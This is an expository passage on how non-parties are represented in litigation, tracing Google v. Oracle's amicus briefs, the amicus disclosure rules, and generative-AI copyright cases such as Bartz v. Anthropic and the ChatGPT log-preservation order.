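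Sun Microsystems created Java, and about six million programmers spent considerable time learning it. In 2005 Google bought a startup called Android and began talks with Sun about a licence. Sun wanted every Java program to run on any machine, Google did not want to impose that condition, and the talks broke down. About 100 Google engineers then spent more than three years building a phone platform. They wrote their own implementing code but copied roughly 11,500 lines of Sun's declaring code so that Java programmers could use the commands they already knew. These lines made up 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in Sun's API.

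Programmers had a stake in the dispute even if they had never worked for either company. If Oracle could forbid the copying, a programmer who moved to a rival platform would have to learn new commands and rewrite old programs. Many existing products also depended on this sort of copying. In the 1980s, Compaq and other manufacturers made computers that ran IBM software by writing their own version of IBM's start-up code behind the same interface, and the makers of Linux did something similar with Unix, an older operating system. But programmers also work for software companies, which did not want rivals to copy, without paying, the commands that customers had learned.

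### Two trials and two reversals

Oracle bought Sun in 2010, sued Google the same year for infringing patents and copyright, and eventually sought $8.8 billion. At the first trial, in 2012, the jury rejected the patent claims. It found that Google had infringed copyright if the copied material was protected, but it could not agree on fair use. Judge William Alsup, who ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* in 2025, then held that the material was not protected. The Copyright Act excludes any "method of operation", and he thought the declaring code and its organisation were one. On his reasoning, anyone could offer Java's commands if they wrote their own code to carry them out.

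Appeals from California normally go to the Ninth Circuit, but because Oracle's suit had included patent claims, this one went to the Federal Circuit, a specialised court in Washington, D.C. In 2014 it reversed Alsup, held that copyright covered the copied lines, and sent the fair use question back for another trial. Google asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, but the justices declined, according to the case archive Oyez. In 2016 a second jury found that the copying was fair use, and two years later the Federal Circuit reversed again. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* (2021) quotes the court's view that there was "nothing fair" about copying Oracle's code exactly to do the same job in a rival product.

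These rulings bound fewer people than programmers feared. The Federal Circuit applies the law of the circuit where a case began to copyright questions, and its reading of that law does not bind the Ninth Circuit or the trial courts in that circuit. But a software owner could bring a later copyright dispute before the Federal Circuit by adding a patent claim, and companies deciding whether to copy an interface had no other appeals ruling as prominent to guide them.

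Google petitioned the Supreme Court again in January 2019. The docket for *No. 18-956* shows that on 29 April the justices asked for the views of the Solicitor General, the Justice Department lawyer who represents the government before them. They had done the same with Google's first petition. Both times, the government advised against hearing the case. The justices followed that advice in 2015 but took the case in November 2019.

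### The friends of each side

*Brief of 78 Amici Curiae Computer Scientists in Support of Petitioner* (2019) urged the Supreme Court to take the case. The computer scientists needed the Court's permission to file, which it granted on the day it accepted Google's petition. Several dozen more briefs followed, some supporting Google and others Oracle, with computer scientists on both sides.

A Stanford law clinic wrote the *Brief Amici Curiae of 83 Computer Scientists in Support of Petitioner* (2020), and a New York University clinic wrote the *Brief of Amici Curiae Small, Medium, and Open Source Technology Organizations*. Pamela Samuelson, who had opposed Google's book settlement, was a lawyer on the *Brief of 72 Intellectual Property Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2020). A separate group filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Software Innovators, Startups, and Investors* (2020).

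Large commercial law firms worked on three amicus briefs supporting Oracle: *Brief for Professor Eugene H. Spafford* (Spafford, Ding and colleagues, 2020), *Brief of Amici Curiae Nine Professors and Scholars of Intellectual Property Law* (2020), and *Brief of Former Sun Executive Scott McNealy as Amicus Curiae* (2020), from Sun's former chief executive.

| Outsiders | For Google | For Oracle |
|---|---|---|
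| Computer specialists | 83 in one brief | 5 in one brief |
| Intellectual property scholars | 72 in one brief | 9 in one brief |
| People from the industry | Startups, investors, small firms and open-source groups | Sun's former chief executive |

The headcounts favour Google, but they mainly measure how many signatures each group collected. Nobody polled the six million Java programmers. The United States filed in support of Oracle and, unlike any of the scientists or startups, also argued in court. Certpool's *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc* lists a deputy solicitor general, Malcolm Stewart, among the lawyers who argued the case in October 2020.

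### What the justices took from them

Google won by six votes to two in April 2021. Justice Amy Coney Barrett did not take part. Breyer went through the four fair use factors:

- The nature of the work favoured Google because much of the value of declaring code comes from the programmers who have learned it.
- The purpose was transformative, since Google used the code to create a new platform for smartphones.
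- The amount was small, and Google had taken only what programmers needed in order to use their existing skills.
- The market factor favoured Google as well, because Android did not replace Sun's product for desktop computers, and enforcing the copyright could have harmed the public by limiting new programs.

People who were not parties therefore mattered a great deal to the result. The majority counted the effort programmers had put into learning Java and the products the public might lose as reasons to rule for Google. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with Justice Samuel Alito, thought the harm to Oracle was plain. He noted that Amazon had used the free availability of Android to negotiate a 97.5% discount on its Java licence.

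The law firm Dorsey's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) called the win "plainly indebted to the amici curiae". The opinion partly supports this. Breyer quoted several amici who supported Google, including the 83 scientists, who had argued that programming languages spread widely because people were free to write their own versions of the interfaces. But he also noted that these briefs summarised what witnesses had already told the jury. The witnesses had explained that programs need shared interfaces to work together, that companies often reuse them, and that Sun had used other people's interfaces in making Java. The briefs may have convinced the justices that the witnesses spoke for much of the industry. Still, Google's lawyers had put the facts in the record, and they did so because Google needed Java programmers to write for its phones.

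Google and the other programmers wanted slightly different things. Google had asked the justices to hold either that copyright did not cover the declaring code or that copying it was fair use, and either ruling would end the suit. The majority assumed for argument's sake that the code was protected and decided only the fair use question. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Google v. Oracle* quotes their reason, "the rapidly changing technological, economic, and business-related circumstances". Fed Circuit Blog (2021) recounts Thomas's objection that the majority had skipped a question clearly before the Court and so distorted its fair use analysis.

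A developer with little money would have gained more from Alsup's 2012 ruling, which allowed anyone to copy an interface. Under the 2021 ruling, the developer has a defence that depends on facts such as how much code was copied and whether the new product competes with the old one. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) accordingly described the holding as "relatively narrow". The narrow holding did protect companies that sell quite different software. They had not been in court either, and they could still argue that their own cases were different. Schauer had recommended roughly this approach for the early cases on any question.

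### Who may file, and who has to say who paid

In 2019, an outsider who wanted to file an amicus brief at the Supreme Court needed the consent of both parties or the Court's permission. Google gave blanket consent that December. Since January 2023, the Court has accepted any amicus brief filed on time. The courts of appeals follow Rule 29 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which governed the briefs in the Ross appeal. Trial courts have no national rule on amicus briefs, so judges set their own terms.

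Under Rule 29, the federal government and the states may file amicus briefs without consent or permission. Anyone else needs the consent of all parties or the court's permission, and the court may refuse a brief that would force a judge to step aside, for instance because the judge's relative wrote it. The brief is due seven days after the main brief of the side it supports and may be half as long, usually up to 6,500 words. The filer may not reply to the other side's answer and may speak at the hearing only with the court's permission.

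The rule also requires an amicus to disclose whether a party's lawyer wrote any of the brief and whether a party or its lawyer helped pay for it. The amicus must name anyone else who gave money for the brief, however little, except its own members and lawyers. Because members are exempt, a company can pay for a brief without being named by joining an association and having the association file it.

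A committee of judges and lawyers spent nearly six years on changes to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 29, which governs amicus briefs, according to SoCal Appellate's *Some FRAP 29 amendments move forward* (2025). One early proposal would have required everyone except governments to get the court's permission to file, even when the parties consented. More than 400 comment letters arrived, and lawyers for both plaintiffs and defendants opposed the proposal. The Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) kept the option of filing with the parties' consent.

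The committee also proposed to narrow the gap for members by requiring an association to name anyone who had joined within the past year and given more than $100 towards the brief. The Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, approved the package in September 2025. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026 but never did. In March 2026 Dever and Eid, the chairs of the two committees responsible, asked the Supreme Court to let them withdraw it, in *Request to Withdraw Proposed Amendments to Appellate Rules 29 and 32* (2026). The Conference's executive committee had become concerned that people would stop contributing if they had to disclose their membership publicly. In April the advisory committee voted 5–1 to drop the requirement, as Eid (2026) records in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Appellate Rules*.

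The old rule therefore remains in force. The Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) sets out the revised text, which the committee sent to the Conference for its September 2026 session. It would require an amicus to name anyone who gave or pledged more than $100 for the brief, but still not its members. It would also have to:

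- say whether a party or its lawyers own or control most of the organisation;
- describe its identity, history, experience and interests;
- give the date of its creation if it is less than a year old.

If the Supreme Court adopts this version and sends it to Congress by 1 May 2027, it can take effect on 1 December 2027.

The committee admitted that the members' exception "allows for easy evasion". It kept the exception partly because small groups often have to ask their members for money when a case comes up, and would otherwise have to disclose who paid. Large groups can pay from their general budgets and would have nothing to disclose. Privacy is also a serious argument for the exception. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the civil rights organisation NAACP, whose members had good reason to fear reprisals. But under the exception, judges who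 read a trade association's brief will not know whether one member company paid for all of it.

### Do the briefs change results?

Amicus briefs used to be uncommon. Allison Orr Larsen, a law professor at William & Mary, told a presidential commission that the Supreme Court received about one per case in the 1950s and about five in the 1990s. In the 2015 case on same-sex marriage, it received 147. According to Supreme Court Report's *Friends of the Court*, outsiders filed 8,263 briefs in the 535 cases the justices agreed to hear from the 2017 term to the 2025 term, or about 15 per case.

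The best-known study of the effect of amicus briefs is by Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill, who in 2000 examined more than 6,000 Supreme Court cases from 1946 to 1995. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2011) reports that the share of argued cases with at least one amicus brief rose from about 23% in the first decade to 85% in the last. Kearney and Merrill found that a side with one or two briefs won somewhat more often when its opponent had none, but a large advantage in numbers brought little further benefit. Briefs that the justices cited were no more likely to be on the winning side than briefs they did not cite. The pattern fits the idea that justices look for useful arguments rather than count supporters.

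Researchers disagree about whether amicus briefs help the side they support, and by how much. In 1993 Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan matched pairs of similar cases, one with amicus support and one without, and found no advantage for the supported side. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt (2013) studied cases from 1946 to 2001 and measured each group's influence by how well connected it was to other groups that file briefs. Support from well-connected groups made little difference when one side had far more briefs, but it helped when both sides had about the same number.

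None of these studies can fully separate influence from selection, because groups choose which cases to join and may prefer the side that was going to win anyway. Citations do not prove influence either, since a justice who has already reached a conclusion can look through the briefs for support. Solimine (2016), in *Retooling the Amicus Machine*, noted that in that year's Supreme Court case on Texas abortion clinics, the majority cited amicus briefs, while the two main dissents cited none.

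Research on what the briefs contain is more useful for judging whether they make up for the absence of third parties. Spriggs and Wahlbeck (1997), in *Amicus curiae and the role of information at the Supreme Court*, compared the arguments in the Court's majority opinions with those in the briefs. The justices were much less likely to adopt arguments from a brief that contained only points the parties had not made. This puts outsiders whose interests no party shares at a disadvantage, because the parties will seldom raise their arguments. The finding is also in tension with the revised Rule 29, under which judges would discourage any brief that merely repeats the parties' arguments.

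Justices do take new facts from amicus briefs. In *The Trouble with Amicus Facts*, Larsen (2014) examined recent opinions that cited a brief to support a factual statement. She found that the justices often cited the brief itself rather than the study or survey behind it, and that the parties rarely checked these claims. *Dodgy Data From Amicus Briefs Influencing The Supreme Court* (Today's General Counsel, 2014) reports 124 such citations from 2008 to 2013, and Larsen estimates that they made up about one in five of all citations to amicus briefs. Some of the claims rested on blog posts, emails or research that the group filing the brief had paid for.

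Liptak (2014) described one of her examples in the New York Times. In a 2011 case about background checks on scientists, Alito cited an amicus brief for the figure that more than 88% of American companies check their workers' backgrounds. The brief did not disclose the figure's source. A witness who gave that figure at a trial would have been asked where it came from. The surveys of Betamax owners went through that kind of questioning, and Breyer could rely on testimony that Oracle's lawyers had been free to challenge.

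Outsiders also differ in how easily they can file. *The Amicus Machine* (2016), by Larsen and Neal Devins, describes how a fairly small group of specialist Supreme Court lawyers decides which voices the justices should hear. The specialists recruit suitable organisations, a practice the paper calls wrangling, and coordinate the briefs so that each makes a different point. Larsen and Devins thought this was good for the Court on balance, because the justices get better information than they would from whoever happened to write in.

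People outside those networks, such as small software projects, get an excellent lawyer if a specialist thinks they would help a client's case, but nobody contacts them if their story hurts both sides. Supreme Court Report's figures show that filing is both open and concentrated. Three-quarters of the 6,700 filers since 2017 appear only once, and together they account for about a third of the briefs. The three busiest filers, the Cato Institute, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Washington Legal Foundation, led 755 briefs between them, about one in twenty. They are repeat players in Galanter's sense, except that they can build up experience without being sued.

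### What an amicus cannot do

An amicus has no control over the case. Only Google and Oracle called and cross-examined witnesses at the 2012 and 2016 trials. A programmer who thought both companies had misdescribed how people use interfaces could not have testified unless Google or Oracle had asked. A brief on appeal comes too late to correct the record, and its author does not write under oath or answer questions.

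An amicus also cannot appeal or stop the parties from settling. If Google had accepted its defeat in 2018, the 78 computer scientists could not have asked the Supreme Court to reverse it. Google could also have settled with Oracle at any point before April 2021, and both Federal Circuit rulings would then have stood. Unlike the Google Books settlement, this one would not have needed a judge's approval.

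Someone who wants a party's rights, such as filing motions and seeking further review, has to intervene in the case. Eid's report contains a working draft of a rule on intervention in appeals, under which filing as an amicus would be the "preferred method for a nonparty to be heard". A private intervenor would have to show a legal interest of its own in the case, "apart from the precedential effect of a decision". Programmers who feared only the precedent the case might set in Google v. Oracle would have failed that test. The restriction is practical because every appeals ruling sets a precedent that affects somebody. If that were enough to join a case, each of the 83 computer scientists could have become a party, and so could Oracle's supporters.

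## The first generative AI lawsuits and their settlements, 2022–2026

In November 2022 several anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, a tool that writes code. It was one of the first suits over generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or music after training on huge numbers of existing works. Within a year, American courts had more than a dozen generative AI cases, though the plaintiffs were not representative of the people affected.

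### The sample

Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor at George Washington University, examined 14 private suits filed by 1 October 2023. She argued that judges were already regulating AI by deciding these cases. Eleven of the cases were in the Northern District of California, where many big technology companies have their headquarters. Many of the plaintiffs were well-resourced authors, artists or large companies, and some suits overlapped heavily. For example, Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued both OpenAI and Meta on essentially the same theory.

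She saw advantages in lawsuits. A judge can ask which parts of one artist's book a company copied, which is easier to answer than whether AI will replace artists. Suits also draw attention to a problem. For example, Karla Ortiz, an artist suing the image-generator company Stability AI, testified before a Senate subcommittee in 2023.

Litigation may also force companies to disclose information, although in her main example the company avoided doing so. A man named Walters sued OpenAI for libel in a Georgia state court, and OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court. OpenAI had to prove that the two sides were citizens of different states, so the federal judge ordered it to identify every member of the companies behind it. OpenAI withdrew its request instead. Later suits led to more disclosure. For example, Suno, which makes a music generator, admitted in its 2024 answer to the record companies'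 lawsuit that it had trained on essentially all the decent-quality music files it could reach on the open internet.

Her worries were largely Schauer's, applied to AI. In one of the 14 cases, the photo agency Getty Images showed the court a picture by Stability AI of two footballers with merged arms and a blurred Getty watermark. The watermark is relevant to Getty's trademark claim, which none of the other cases included, but a striking picture could also influence how a judge thinks about copyright. Early rulings can also last a long time. In the 1990s, one appeals court interpreted a new statute on websites' liability for their users' posts, and courts still follow its interpretation.

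Some injuries also fit no existing legal claim. Judges tend to dismiss privacy suits unless the plaintiff shows a concrete harm, so a person who merely objects to a company training on his old posts may be unable to pursue a claim.

Solow-Niederman proposed more litigation, by more kinds of people in more places, with narrow rulings in the first cases. This would make each unusual case matter less. But people sue when they have something to gain, and she acknowledged having no answer for interests with no money attached.

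The number of suits has grown since, and in July 2026 Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported dozens of copyright cases over language models. News publishers, record companies and film studios are now suing alongside authors and artists. The cases are still concentrated in California and New York, according to AEI's *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms*. In April 2025 a panel of federal judges sent the California authors' suits against OpenAI to one judge in New York who already had several similar cases. This avoids much duplicated work, but it leaves fewer judges to reach different answers.

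Readers, students and researchers are not among the plaintiffs, because nobody has a legal claim for the loss of a model that a developer never built. Few of the defendants are small developers. Small developers can rely on the large companies to argue that training is fair use, since both want the same ruling, but not to refuse an expensive settlement.

### The programmers' suit against GitHub

GitHub hosts code, much of it under open-source licences that let anyone copy it, usually on condition that the copy keeps the author's name and the licence terms. The plaintiffs in *Doe v. GitHub* alleged that Copilot had been trained on their code and could reproduce pieces of it without their names or the licence terms.

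The plaintiffs relied on breach of the licences and on a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids removing information about a work's owner, rather than on ordinary copyright infringement. That section carries damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. The judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed their privacy claims in May 2023 because they had not identified any specific private information at issue, as Solow-Niederman recounts. In January 2024 he dismissed most of their state-law claims.

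In mid-2024 Tigar also dismissed the claim about ownership information. He held that the section applied only to identical copies, and the programmers had not shown that Copilot was likely to produce identical copies of their code. Their claim for breach of the licences survived. Other judges had read the section differently, so he let the programmers appeal before the case continued, and in December 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed to hear the appeal.

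The appeal concerns many people besides programmers. News organisations have used the same section against OpenAI, partly because it does not require copyright registration. If the Ninth Circuit decides that the section covers only identical copies, photographers and journalists in the western states will find it much less useful against AI companies, since a model usually changes what it reproduces. If it does not, anyone who publishes a code model trained on open-source software may face a claim for every close imitation the model produces. That includes the makers of free models, who have no more money for damages than the programmers do.

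### Datasets that anyone could download

In late 2020 EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released the Pile, about 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources for training language models. One source was Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that the developer Shawn Presser had taken from a pirate site. Presser wanted independent developers to have something like the book collections that OpenAI was using privately. Nobody had asked the writers, who were third parties with no part in the project, just as its users later had no part in the lawsuits.

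In 2023 a Danish anti-piracy group, the Rights Alliance, demanded that the site hosting Books3 take it down, and the site did so. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing datasets, also stopped offering it. No judge ruled on whether a volunteer could lawfully share such a collection for research. The host had no reason to pay to defend somebody else's dataset, and the developers who used it had no say in its removal.

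In October 2023 a group of authors including the former Arkansas governor Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg. They soon dropped EleutherAI from the suit but kept the three companies as defendants.

Disclosing training data also made companies easier to sue. Meta's paper on the first Llama model stated that the training data included Books3, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* quoted that in their complaint. Authors later sued Nvidia, Databricks and Apple over the same collection. Plaintiffs have much less to cite when a company says nothing about its data, and Meta said far less about the data for Llama 2. *When AI Broke Law* (Berkman Klein Center, 2026) quotes Solow-Niederman's later objection to AI companies arguing that data is public enough to scrape and then "private enough to keep secret".

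Takedowns can also affect ordinary research. In January 2025 Hugging Face disabled a copy of MATH, a standard set of competition problems for testing models, after a complaint from Art of Problem Solving, an education company.

EleutherAI responded by building a replacement dataset. In June 2025, it and several partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text, along with two models that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. The legal pressure did not end open research, and it led to a dataset that authors have little reason to object to. But the replacement took years, and the Llama models were already about two years old. Stella Biderman, who directs EleutherAI, said the lawsuits had made companies more secretive without much changing what they trained on.

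### Two judges on the same act

On 23 June 2025 Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was fair use, calling it "quintessentially transformative", as Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* recounts. Scanning millions of printed books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that the company owned and then destroyed. But Anthropic had earlier downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a "central library", whether or not it would train on them. Alsup held that this was infringement and planned a trial on damages.

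Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites. Two days later Judge Chhabria held that the downloads, like the training itself, were fair use because training was their ultimate purpose. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other users while downloading. Neither ruling bound other judges, so a developer with a collection of pirated books could owe a great deal or nothing, depending on which judge of the same court heard the case.

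They disagreed as sharply about market harm, the fourth fair use factor, and especially about market dilution. The authors suing Meta argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because Llama could not produce more than about 50 words of any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract them. He rejected the second as circular, since any fair use costs the owner the fee for that use.

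He thought the authors had neglected a much better argument. Someone with a model trained on books can quickly produce huge numbers of competing books, which may take sales from human authors even if none copies a sentence. He expected readers to keep buying books by famous novelists, but thought large numbers of machine-written mysteries might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. He believed training without permission would be unlawful in many cases because of this market dilution. But these authors had offered no real evidence of it, and Meta had evidence that Llama had not hurt their sales, so Meta won.

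Alsup compared the same worry to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. In his view, copyright does not protect authors from that kind of competition. Chhabria answered that one person cannot use a schoolchild to turn out countless books.

Alsup's view fits copyright tradition, which normally stops people from copying an author's expression but leaves them free to write competing books. Chhabria can point out that the statute refers to the effect on the market without limiting how the harm occurs. The Justice Department has since argued against his theory in the New York case against OpenAI.

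If dilution counts, a small developer's research model with few users has a better defence than a popular chatbot, because it produces fewer competing books. No small developer was present to make that point, and Meta had no reason to.

Chhabria's ruling bound only thirteen authors, so other authors could still sue Meta with better evidence. Alsup expanded a suit by three authors to cover hundreds of thousands of books.

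### The Anthropic settlement

That summer Alsup certified a class of copyright owners. Nobody had asked for the exact definition he chose, as Authors Alliance observed at the time, according to Wolters Kluwer. A book qualified if it met these conditions:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from either of two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.
- It had an ISBN, the standard book number, or Amazon's equivalent.
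- The owner had registered the copyright in the United States within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication.

The last condition, prompt registration, excluded most of the seven million files. It was included because only owners who register promptly can claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss and normally range from $750 per work to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Alsup also declined to certify a class for Books3, another dataset Anthropic had downloaded, because the dataset's records were too poor to identify the books reliably.

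The final list had 482,460 works, so statutory damages could in theory have ranged from about $360 million to $72 billion. Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the class certification but settled before the court decided whether to.

Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in four instalments, plus $3,000 for each work on the list beyond 500,000. None of the money can return to Anthropic. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two firms representing the class, reported in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that the company also agreed to destroy the pirated files. Anthropic stated that it had not used the two pirate collections to train any commercial model.

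In return, owners gave up claims over what Anthropic had done with the listed works up to 25 August 2025, including any training. They kept every claim over its later conduct and its models' output. The agreement gave Anthropic no licence for future use. The Google Books settlement had included such a licence, which was what most troubled Judge Chin.

Alsup did not approve the deal at the first hearing. He wanted a definite list of works, and he reviewed the notice to class members several times. In his opinion granting preliminary approval, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, he explained that without such a list, owners might never receive a notice and later be unsure whether they had lost the right to sue. Alsup then retired, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case.

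The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated 20 July 2026, records that notices went to nearly 595,000 possible class members. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by mid-April, and there were only 350 valid, timely opt-outs. About 6,800 had opted out of the Google Books settlement. The comparison favours the later settlement, though a payment for past conduct is also easier to accept than a permanent arrangement for selling one's books.

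She received 54 objections and comments and overruled all the objections. Some authors thought $3,000 a book was far too little, but she considered the risk of losing at trial or on appeal too great. Others asked her to order Anthropic to delete its models or name its sources, but she could not do that when reviewing this agreement.

Many more complained that the list left out their books. The judge held that people outside the class had no standing to object, and that they had lost nothing because they could still sue. In *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), Authors Alliance thought that the most substantial objections came from these outsiders, and noted that some authors had already filed suits. Each objector at the hearing in May had only a couple of minutes to speak.

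The right to sue is of limited value to authors who never registered their books. They must usually register an American work before suing over it, and even then they cannot collect statutory damages or lawyers' fees for copying that began before registration. Proving a measurable loss from one pirated copy of a novel would cost far more than the loss itself. Some of these authors had relied on their publishers to register the copyright. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), on a blog that warns authors about bad publishing deals, quotes one whose publisher had failed to register three of her books and would still take half the payment for two others.

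Owners who did not respond fared worst in the class. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, if nobody with rights in a book claimed or opted out, its owners would receive nothing and lose their right to sue over the past conduct. In April, roughly 40,000 works had neither a claim nor an opt-out. Martínez-Olguín accepted two late opt-outs. One was from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had learned of the settlement from a friend the day after the deadline and then had a stroke. She told the court that she spoke Spanish and had received no notice in a language she could understand.

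By default, author and publisher split the payment equally for most trade books under a current contract. Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list, so its half would be about $21 million before costs, according to Writer Beware. Many authors resented the equal split. In October 2026 the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the case, told the judge that the process for resolving disputes between claimants was confusing and favoured publishers, as PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) reports.

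The class's lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees. The judge awarded them about $101.5 million and gave each class representative $15,000 of the $50,000 requested. Two groups of lawyers she had excluded from the fees appealed, as did one class member. The first payments went out in the week of 23 November 2026. They were about 70% of the total for each undisputed work, or $2,203.56 a work according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*.

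### The price for everyone else

The settlement did not decide whether companies may train AI on books. After the approval, Anthropic's deputy general counsel told Reuters that the ruling that training is fair use "remains the law today", but it is one trial judge's ruling. The parties settled before either side had appealed it, so the Ninth Circuit had no chance in this case to make a rule on training for the whole circuit, a problem Fiss would have recognised. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have brought their own suits, so another judge may still have to decide the question.

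The settlement paid about $3,000 a work, four times the usual statutory minimum, and any lawyer writing to an AI developer can now cite that figure. At that rate, the books in Books3 would cost about $590 million, or $59 million if only one in ten met the registration test. Anthropic could pay, having announced a $13 billion investment in the company three days before the parties filed the agreement. A university group or a volunteer project would have to delete the data and hope that nobody sued.

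But the price was for pirated copies, not for training. On Alsup's reasoning, a developer who buys a book and scans it owes the author nothing more. At $10 for a second-hand copy, the same number of books would cost about $2 million before scanning. Volunteers could not afford that either, but a well-funded university could, and settlements should not deter it from trying. The settlement price is also a poor guide for a developer who trains on web pages, since there is usually no copy to buy and Alsup was not asked to rule on them.

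### The music settlements

In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, whose software generates songs from a written description. They claimed both had copied recordings on a huge scale to train their models. No judge had ruled on fair use in either case before the first settlements.

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. Udio paid an undisclosed sum, and the two agreed to launch a licensed service in 2026 where people could make and share songs but not take them elsewhere. Udio immediately stopped letting customers download their songs. Subscribers who had paid to make music they could release or use in videos could no longer take their work off the site. After many complaints, Udio reopened downloads for 48 hours in early November. Warner settled with Udio later that month.

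Warner also settled with Suno, on 25 November. Suno said that it would introduce licensed models in 2026 and retire the old ones. Free users would then be able to play and share new songs but not download them, while paying users would have a monthly download limit and could pay for more. Universal and Sony were not part of the deal.

These were ordinary contracts between companies, so there was no fairness hearing. Udio subscribers had no way to learn the terms or to object before they took effect. A court order against Udio might well have been harsher, since it could have closed the service. But users would probably have had some warning of a trial, and the loss of their work might have come up in arguments over the order.

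Udio's customers had an interest in downloading their songs that neither company shared. Universal wanted to keep generated songs off streaming services, where they compete with its artists, and Udio wanted to stay in business, so ending downloads served both companies.

The record companies promised that musicians could choose whether to let the new services use their voices and songs. Irving Azoff's Music Artists Coalition, which represents performers, welcomed the idea of consent but asked how much of the money performers would receive. Independent musicians had no label negotiating for them. The country singer Tony Justice had filed class actions against Suno and Udio in June 2025, arguing that the big labels' suits would do nothing for people like him.

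## Chatbot users and lawsuits they are not party to, 2024–2026

Udio's subscribers learned about its settlement when their downloads stopped. ChatGPT users had less warning in May 2025, when a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted. A deleted chat still disappeared from the user's screen, but OpenAI had to store a copy.

The order came in the copyright suit that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers objected to the training of models on their articles and also claimed that ChatGPT gave people copies of articles they had not paid for. To prove this, the publishers wanted OpenAI's output logs, its records of what ChatGPT had written for users. OpenAI normally keeps a conversation until the user deletes it, then purges it within 30 days.

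### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025 the publishers complained to the court that OpenAI was still deleting logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge supervising discovery, asked the lawyers to imagine a reader who had used ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, then heard about the suit and asked OpenAI to delete everything. On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve and set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete.

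OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that it already held tens of billions of conversations and the deleted ones would add little. Wang (2025) refused, pointing out that this assumed the deleted chats were much like the rest. The parties planned to draw conclusions from a sample, and if people who had used ChatGPT to read Times articles were more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the surviving ones would understate the copying. She did not know whether this was true, so she told the parties to investigate and invited them to suggest narrower terms.

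On 3 June, OpenAI (2025) filed an objection to the order with Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. It argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone deleted chats to hide copied articles, and that obeying the order would take months of engineering. It also argued that it would have to break its promises to people who used ChatGPT to write wedding vows, plan household budgets or learn about a relative's illness. Stein rejected the objection later that month.

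Companies that expect a lawsuit ordinarily have to stop routinely deleting relevant records. Wang applied that duty, but the records were unusually personal and belonged to hundreds of millions of people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

### Two outsiders ask to join

On 19 May Jason Bramble, who was not a lawyer, asked to intervene on behalf of the company Spark Innovations. Wang refused ten days later because a company cannot appear in federal court without a lawyer. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, filed his own two-page motion on 6 June. He claimed a constitutional right to privacy in his chats and a contractual right to have OpenAI delete them on schedule.

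An outsider can join a case under Rule 24 in two main ways. A judge must admit someone who applies in time, has an interest in the property or transaction the suit is about, and might be unable to protect that interest once the case is over, unless an existing party adequately represents it. A judge may also admit someone whose claim or defence shares a question of law or fact with the suit, after considering whether this would delay the parties. (A federal statute can also give a right to intervene, but Hunt cited none.) Either way, the applicant must attach a pleading that sets out the claim or defence.

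Hunt had not attached one, and on 20 June Wang denied his motion for that reason alone. Because his was the second motion against the same order, she also explained why it would have failed anyway.

She thought Hunt had filed too late, because the publishers had described the deletions in a letter to the court on 13 February, nearly four months earlier. That is a demanding standard for a member of the public, who would have had to follow the filings in a newspaper's copyright suit to know that his chats were at issue. There was also no order to challenge until 13 May, 24 days before Hunt filed.

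The judge also thought Hunt lacked the right kind of interest in the case. The suit was about whether OpenAI had infringed copyright, and Hunt wanted to argue about privacy, which she called a collateral issue. She thought any harm was speculative, because her order required OpenAI to keep the chats, not to give them to the publishers. Hunt had predicted that an order to disclose them would follow, but he offered no support for this. On the more flexible route to intervention, she found that his questions would only delay the ones the court had to decide.

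Hunt had also tried to object to the order directly, but only a party can do that, and he could not join the suit because his objection was not what the suit was about. Most discovery orders are likewise separate from the subject of the suit, so the same reasoning would exclude nearly anyone whose records a party holds.

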